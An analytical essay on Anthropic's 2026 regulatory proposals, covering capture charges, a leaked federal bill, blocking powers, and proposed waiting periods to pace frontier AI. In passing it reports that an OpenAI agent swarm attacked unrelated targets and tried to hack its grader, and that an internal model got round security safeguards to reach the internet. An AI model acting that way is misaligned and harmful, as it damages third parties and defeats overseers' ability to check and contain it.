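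Kahn doubts that safety rules would let China win the AI race, and notes that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. But labelling is not much like pre-release testing. China's 2023 rules, which require a security assessment before many public chatbots launch, would have been a closer comparison, though officials use them largely to police political content. Kahn also points out that America won the Cold War while strictly regulating nuclear material.

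Kahn's main comparison is with restaurants. San Francisco has more than 3,000 of them, despite food safety rules that large chains can satisfy more easily than family businesses. He thinks the rules have limited their number somewhat but left the public better off. The example shows that a rule can favour big firms and still be worthwhile, but it is weak evidence about whether competition would survive in frontier AI, where far fewer firms can afford to compete. His other example, the car industry, is closer to frontier AI. It is fairly concentrated, and he does not think regulation is the primary reason.

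Accelerationist investors also object to how Anthropic talks about AI. One of them, Gavin Baker, blamed Amodei's warnings for public hostility to AI and for some of the opposition to new data centres. If he is right, Anthropic's advocacy slows innovation even where no law passes, and exempting small firms would not help. Amodei replied that the public distrusts companies and governments in general, and that AI firms would win people over by curing cancer rather than through cheerful marketing. Baker also repeated a second-hand rumour that Amodei expected Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. The rumour is weak evidence of such a plan, and Anthropic called it "complete and utter nonsense".

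### Open-weights models

The fear of capture is most plausible for open-weights models, which compete directly with Claude and which Anthropic does not release. Eric Miller, a regulatory adviser, makes the critics' case in *Anthropic Armageddon* (Washington Examiner, 2026). He compares Anthropic to a drug company that designs an approval process so expensive that no generic drug can enter the market. He argues that only rich companies could afford independent tests, and that restrictions on open models would push their users towards paid services such as Anthropic's.

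In July 2026 Nvidia organised a public letter defending open-weights models. Masnick (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that OpenAI and Google did not sign at first but later did, leaving Anthropic as the only leading developer that had not. Anthropic said it opposed a ban, but Masnick argues that its conditions for open-weights models would forbid whatever makes them useful.

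Amodei addressed the wider charge on X in August, writing that Anthropic designs its proposals to slow the leading companies and give smaller rivals an edge. His examples were the exemptions in the California bills, stricter federal tests for frontier models than for weaker ones, and his idea of slowing only the very best models while others catch up. He overstated the exemption in SB 53, as he had in 2025, but the other two proposals do favour challengers.

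The proposals favour a challenger only while it is behind. Once an open-weights developer reaches the frontier, it faces the strict tests, which a model with public weights may be unable to pass, as Anthropic conceded in 2024. The proposals could therefore help open models follow the leaders but prevent them from ever taking the lead. That restriction is justified if powerful open models are as dangerous as Anthropic believes. If they are not, Anthropic would have persuaded the government to suppress a competing product.

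Amodei also thinks critics underrate how well fair institutions spread power, and compares courts with mob justice. He supports a proposal from Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis for a body like FINRA, the private organisation through which American brokers regulate themselves under federal supervision. Stigler would have been suspicious of that model, because the industry pays for the regulator and helps run it.

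### Who pays a fixed cost

Sacks has also argued that safeguards for advanced systems could weigh more heavily on smaller companies and independent developers, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). Simple arithmetic supports him. If compliance cost every covered developer $10 million a year, a firm with $500 million in annual revenue would spend 2 percent of it on compliance. Anthropic, whose revenue was running at about $65 billion a year in August 2026, would spend about 0.015 percent, or 1/130 of the smaller firm's share.

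An exemption for firms with revenue below $500 million does not help those just above the threshold. A firm that keeps 20 percent of its revenue as profit earns $100 million at the threshold. Once it must pay the $10 million, it needs revenue of $550 million to make the same profit. A slow-growing firm might therefore prefer to stay below the threshold. A firm growing as fast as Anthropic did in the first eight months of 2026, when its revenue rose more than sevenfold, would go from $500 million to $550 million in under two weeks.

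The $10 million figure is invented, and complying with SB 53 probably costs less. Heavier duties, such as repeated outside audits, could cost more. Lawmakers could reduce the burden on smaller developers by phasing in duties as revenue grows, or by charging large developers for a public testing service that smaller ones use for free.

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation, a privacy law that took effect in 2018, offers some evidence from another industry. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside technology suppliers of more than 27,000 websites. Within a week of the law taking effect, the sites cut their use of suppliers for EU users by 15 percent. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so concentration in that market rose by 17 percent, largely to the benefit of Google and Facebook. The overall effect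 had faded by the end of 2018 but persisted among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found that the law drove about a third of apps out of Google's app store and halved the arrival of new ones.

These are serious effects, but the privacy law applies to almost any firm that handles Europeans' data, including tiny ones, so the studies are better evidence for thresholds than against targeted rules. But websites favoured large suppliers, apparently in part because those looked legally safer. Even with thresholds, businesses buying AI might likewise prefer a developer whose models had passed an official evaluation.

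### The leaked bill of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Like Sacks before them, safety advocates accused the company of shaping the law for its own benefit, but they thought the draft was too weak.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes how the leaked bill would let the government block a model. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, exceed the limits in SB 53 (50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage), and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and prove its case, and no other agency or official could suspend a model. Independent evaluators would check developers' models and report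 any imminent risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided the fee did not depend on the result.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compares Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim found that the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some areas, including company security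 and automated AI research.

The instructions to the court drew particular criticism. Judges would not defer to the department or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm a blocking order might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that the draft did not tell them to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. He thought the bill would probably make a court order harder to get than under existing law.

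Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than it feared a government unable to enforce rules against anyone. The company had some reason for that fear, because in June the Trump administration had temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the court process by saying that the power to halt a model is substantial and "should be guarded against abuse". He wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can when workers are in danger, and agreed that the bar must not be so high that nobody uses the power.

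In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that workplace dangers are ordinary risks, whereas a mistake with a frontier model might be irreversible. He would let the government block the model first and the developer challenge the decision in court quickly afterwards. He took the potential for abuse seriously but thought Anthropic had put its business interests first.

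Amodei replied to the critics in his December post that some congressional offices had asked for the company's June proposals in legislative form and his team had obliged. He said he had not read the text himself because it was not a serious attempt to pass a bill. If it had been, he wrote, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks with legislators, as he had with SB 1047. He took responsibility for two mistakes: packaging the text so that it looked complete and drafting the preemption too broadly.

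He still defended the courts. In his experience, an agency with unlimited power to block releases does not have to follow a rigorous process, and may approve models more readily than one that must justify its decisions to a judge. This is plausible, but a judge can demand reasons after a temporary block as well as before one. His argument also doesn't explain why the draft listed only the harms of blocking. Amodei admitted that Anthropic has biases and asked advocates not to dismiss its views for that reason alone.

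The draft fits poorly with Sacks's version of capture, because a company hoping to burden its rivals would want demanding, expensive evaluators, and these would have been cheap. The draft fits better with the simpler aim of keeping the government from interfering with one's own products, which is also a kind of capture if it leaves the public less protected.

### Telling capture from public-interest lobbying

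A company could make the same public statements in favor of AI regulation whether it wanted safety or protection from competitors, so the most useful evidence comes from choices where safety and profit conflict. For example, Congress could pay for small and open-weights developers' safety tests. The tests would be just as strict, but their cost would no longer keep rivals out. A company that cared mainly about safety would have little reason to object to losing that barrier to entry.

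Private drafts are also more informative than essays. Anthropic's published framework opposed broad preemption, but its confidential draft included it. One discrepancy could be the error Amodei describes. If more drafts became public and they kept departing from the company's stated position, always in its own favour, error would become hard to believe as an explanation. On the other hand, The Information reported that Anthropic disagreed with Google and OpenAI over the Massachusetts proposal for evaluations every four months. Anthropic would have to pay for those evaluations too, though perhaps less than rivals that currently do less testing.

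The remaining evidence has to come from laws in operation. Researchers would need each developer's size, compliance spending and release delays, and the number of new developers that reach the frontier. They could then compare developers just above and just below a threshold, and check whether the tests predicted real dangers. If the tests delayed open models without finding risks that closed models lacked, that would be strong evidence of capture, whatever Anthropic intended in asking for them.

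## When the rules are meant to slow the frontier

"Slowing innovation" can mean at least three things. A law can impose compliance costs by requiring developers to spend staff time and money on tests and reports. It can delay releases by keeping finished models from customers. And it can slow the frontier by making the world's best models improve more slowly than they would without it. A law can do one without the others. For example, a queue for official tests can delay a release without slowing work on the next model.

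Anthropic's October 2024 post was mainly about compliance cost and release delay. By late 2026, Amodei wanted Congress to slow the frontier on purpose.

### The power to block a release

In June 2026, Amodei wrote that disclosure was no longer enough. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities showed that frontier AI could threaten banks and critical infrastructure. He compared frontier models to aeroplanes and wanted rules like the Federal Aviation Administration's, with mandatory testing and government power to block or reverse a release.

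Anthropic set out the details in its Advanced AI Framework the same month. Each large developer would have to engage an independent evaluator, who would see the company's unredacted risk report, examine its most capable models and publish a review. To stop companies shopping for a lenient evaluator, agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. A government agency could then act on any of four grounds:

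- the developer had not completed or published the required documents;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

The agency could fine the developer, forbid it to deploy further models until it fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse of this power, Anthropic wrote, lawmakers could make the agency go through a court, bar it from acting on its own view of the risk, and require it to treat equally capable models alike.

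These powers mostly threaten release delay.

A government order that month is a hard case for this design. It suspended access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, at least for foreign users. Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (2026), an issue of a newsletter on the industry, reports that Anthropic's best models were off the market for twenty days. Anthropic objected that applying the same standard across the industry would halt new releases.

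The objection is consistent with the framework, which would have required one of the four grounds, and perhaps a judge's approval, to block a model. But it also shows how hard it is to predict how many models a blocking power would delay. Every frontier model carries some risk of misuse, so the number depends on how much risk the agency tolerates. The framework's phrase "significant risk" doesn't specify how much. An official who read it strictly could block nearly every frontier model, and a limit on compliance costs wouldn't prevent that.

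### Amodei's reasons for pacing

Pacing means limiting how fast the most advanced models improve, so that safety work can keep up. Anthropic first raised it as an option. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warned that people might lose control of AI through full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. According to Quartz (2026), the post called for a way for developers and governments to slow or temporarily pause together. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that the call was genuine. He told Scientific American, in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, that he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead".

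In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) recommended slowing the frontier, which had previously been only an option. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had launched cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars.

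He also explained why he had not supported a slowdown in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so safety researchers had little to study. He argued that current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, so an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong".

His plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators access much like an employee's, democratic governments and industry would agree on standards and limits, and the United States would seek some coordination with China. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access.

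Amodei wants the opposite policy for the products that AI helps to create. In the June essay he wrote that he worries more about regulators slowing progress on these products than about their missing a risk. A new drug typically spends seven to eight years in the American or European regulatory pipeline, and a surge of AI-designed drugs could create a backlog. He suggested that agencies set standards now for accepting AI predictions of toxicity in place of some animal tests, and for trials that simulate part of the control group.

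Pacing AI and reforming drug approval are compatible policies. If pacing delayed the discovery of a drug by one year and reform cut its approval from eight years to six, patients would still get it a year sooner. If Congress slowed AI and left drug approval as it was, they would get the drug a year later.

### The waiting period

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Risk assessments would now come at the start of training or internal use, and the government could block those activities as well as releases. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) summarises pacing the frontier as capability thresholds that stop a model if its safety and security have not improved to match.

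The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

Lawmakers would have to decide when the waiting period begins and which models it covers. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, sketches one solution for a slightly broader ban that would allow only safety testing during the wait. The wait would begin when the developer filed a digital fingerprint of the model's weights with an auditor. The ban would cover any model substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait, so a company could not avoid it by improving its models in many small steps. The auditor could allow early use in an emergency.

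Anthropic adopted a 14-day version for itself as an experiment. It postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Dozens of technical staff had already moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were following, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

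Investors did not seem to mind the plan. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent that morning, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). But one morning's trading is weak evidence of what a delay costs.

Fable 5 was already available when the government issued its order in June, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, at least 132 days later. A 90-day wait is about two-thirds of that gap. During the wait, the company can't use the new model for capabilities research, but it can sell the model, use it for safety work, and continue capabilities research with the previous model. Suppose the new model would make that research 20 percent faster. In a 60-day wait, the company does work that would have taken 50 days with the new model, so it loses 10 days.

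| Wait | Share of a 132-day gap | Research time lost |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 11% | about 2 days |
| 60 days | 45% | 10 days |
| 90 days | 68% | 15 days |

The 20 percent figure is invented, and the loss grows with the new model's advantage over the old one. If the new model doubled the speed of research, a 60-day wait would set research back 30 days. The wait therefore slows research most when each new model is much better than the last, which is also when Amodei most wants a wait.

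Short delays also add up over successive models. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by about four months, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. Both delays are much shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped pacing would provide.

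Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project reached similar results. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he estimates that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by a median of 3.5 to 5 months. Both estimates rely on the same group's modelling, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

Lifland also estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks that estimate is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so most of the lost time is recoverable. If he is right, the delay, which Amodei called very substantial, is a large sacrifice for the company but barely slows the frontier.

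### Does this reverse the 2024 argument?

The thresholds in Amodei's last principle follow from what Anthropic said in 2024. The RSP already called for training to stop if a model became dangerous before its safeguards were ready. Amodei would now make that a legal duty for every frontier developer.

The waiting period is a bigger change. A careful company could avoid delay under the 2024 proposal by preparing early, but the 60-day wait would apply to a significantly more capable model even if the developer had finished every safeguard and passed every test. But a fixed wait needs less judgement from officials, so developers could plan for it more easily than for a disputed safety review.

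Anthropic did warn that its demands might grow. In its August 2024 letter, 27 months before the November essay, it foresaw more prescriptive rules in as little as two to three years. But it assumed then that the industry would settle its best practices first. In the June framework, Anthropic called the evaluation of frontier AI "young" and acknowledged that a mature system of independent evaluators did not yet exist. Amodei argues for stricter rules on the grounds that the danger has arrived, and does not base his case on the science being ready.

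Critics have reason to think that Amodei's proposals will keep getting stricter. He asked for disclosure in June 2025, for tests and blocking powers a year later, and, by November 2026, for limits on a company's internal research. Sacks had compared the plan to a "DMV for AI" even before Amodei asked for the research limits. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that still tougher measures might become necessary but that "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves", and three months later he called for frontier AI development to slow down.

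A change of mind is reasonable if the facts have changed, and the summer's acceleration and the OpenAI incident were new. The critics would have a weaker case if Amodei had also said what evidence would justify loosening the rules. His proposal lets the agency lengthen the waiting period but has no provision for shortening it.

### Can a race to the top slow anyone down?

Anthropic's hope for a race to the top has had some success with safety frameworks, which its main rivals also adopted. In the November essay, Amodei wrote that one way he encourages this is to ask recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such conversations, he wrote, those companies become much more interested in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz says he likes this mechanism but suspects that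 some candidates name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear.

A company can copy a framework without losing much ground to competitors. A pause would set it back much further, and Anthropic itself dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. Later that year, Constantin reports, the company said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. Under the 2024 policy, crossing a similar threshold could have led to a pause.

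The July 2026 statement "Pacing the Frontier" says that no lab can slow down alone. Suppose three labs are spaced two months apart and the leader stops work for six months. The second lab catches up after two months and then moves ahead, so the frontier slips by only two months, and the lab that stopped is in last place by the end of its pause. If all three labs stop for six months, the frontier slips by six months and the labs stay in the same order.

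The same numbers suggest that a leader can keep its lead through a short delay like Anthropic's in November. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of its internal models got round security safeguards to reach the internet. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly backed Amodei's September call within a day. But public support is easy to give, and only a day before the November essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for its latest model's gains.

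Amodei concedes that Anthropic's strategy has a drawback. A leading company can do more to move its rivals towards better practices, but its lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad tradeoff because he considers even Anthropic's standards far too low.

The media scholar Dave Karpf objects to letting the industry set its own pace. He agrees with Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that commercial incentives encourage a race to the bottom. But he points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A federal law would partly address his objection, since Congress would then set the pace. Whether it would also protect Anthropic's lead depends on which models have to wait. If the wait applied only to models that beat the best in the world, rivals could catch up while the leader waited.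 If it applied to any model that beat its own developer's last one, as annawang's version seems to, every lab would wait and their ranking might not change.

### China, and the charge that pacing is too weak

The usual objection to slowing American AI is that China would not slow down too. Amodei answers, in Mowshowitz's summary, that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. In his September essay, he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese access to data centres abroad. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry attacked the essay. Amodei wants coordination as well as export controls, and the ministry's hostility will not make coordination easier.

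Amodei says the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. If Gould and Bostock's four-month estimate is about right, a 60-day wait would use up between a third and two-thirds of that lead, unless China slowed as well. The slowdown of a year or two that Amodei considers really valuable would use up all of it, which is a serious problem for his plan. Export controls might lengthen the lead, but otherwise the United States can slow down only briefly without China's agreement.

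Lifland starts from the same problem but reaches a more radical conclusion. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, so an agreement with China is probably essential. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and resume only if negotiations failed. He still supports the waiting period and thinks even the 14-day version is useful practice.

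The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he assumes that six more generations of Claude separate us from an AI that nobody can stop. Six waits of 14 days would then delay that AI by 84 days, and only if all progress stopped during each wait. He compares this to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In his view, a company that might destroy the world must take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its competitors do.

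Amodei calls the 14 days a small first step that may grow. He rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build AI safely. If Anthropic ever stopped believing that, he wrote, "we would stop". Häggström and Amodei agree that the danger is grave, so much of their dispute is about what one company's restraint can achieve. In the example of the three labs, a leader that stopped for good would delay the frontier by two months. Häggström would choose that delay. Amodei thinks Anthropic can reduce the risk more by staying at the frontier and pressing for a law that binds everyone, a strategy that depends on Congress as well as Anthropic.
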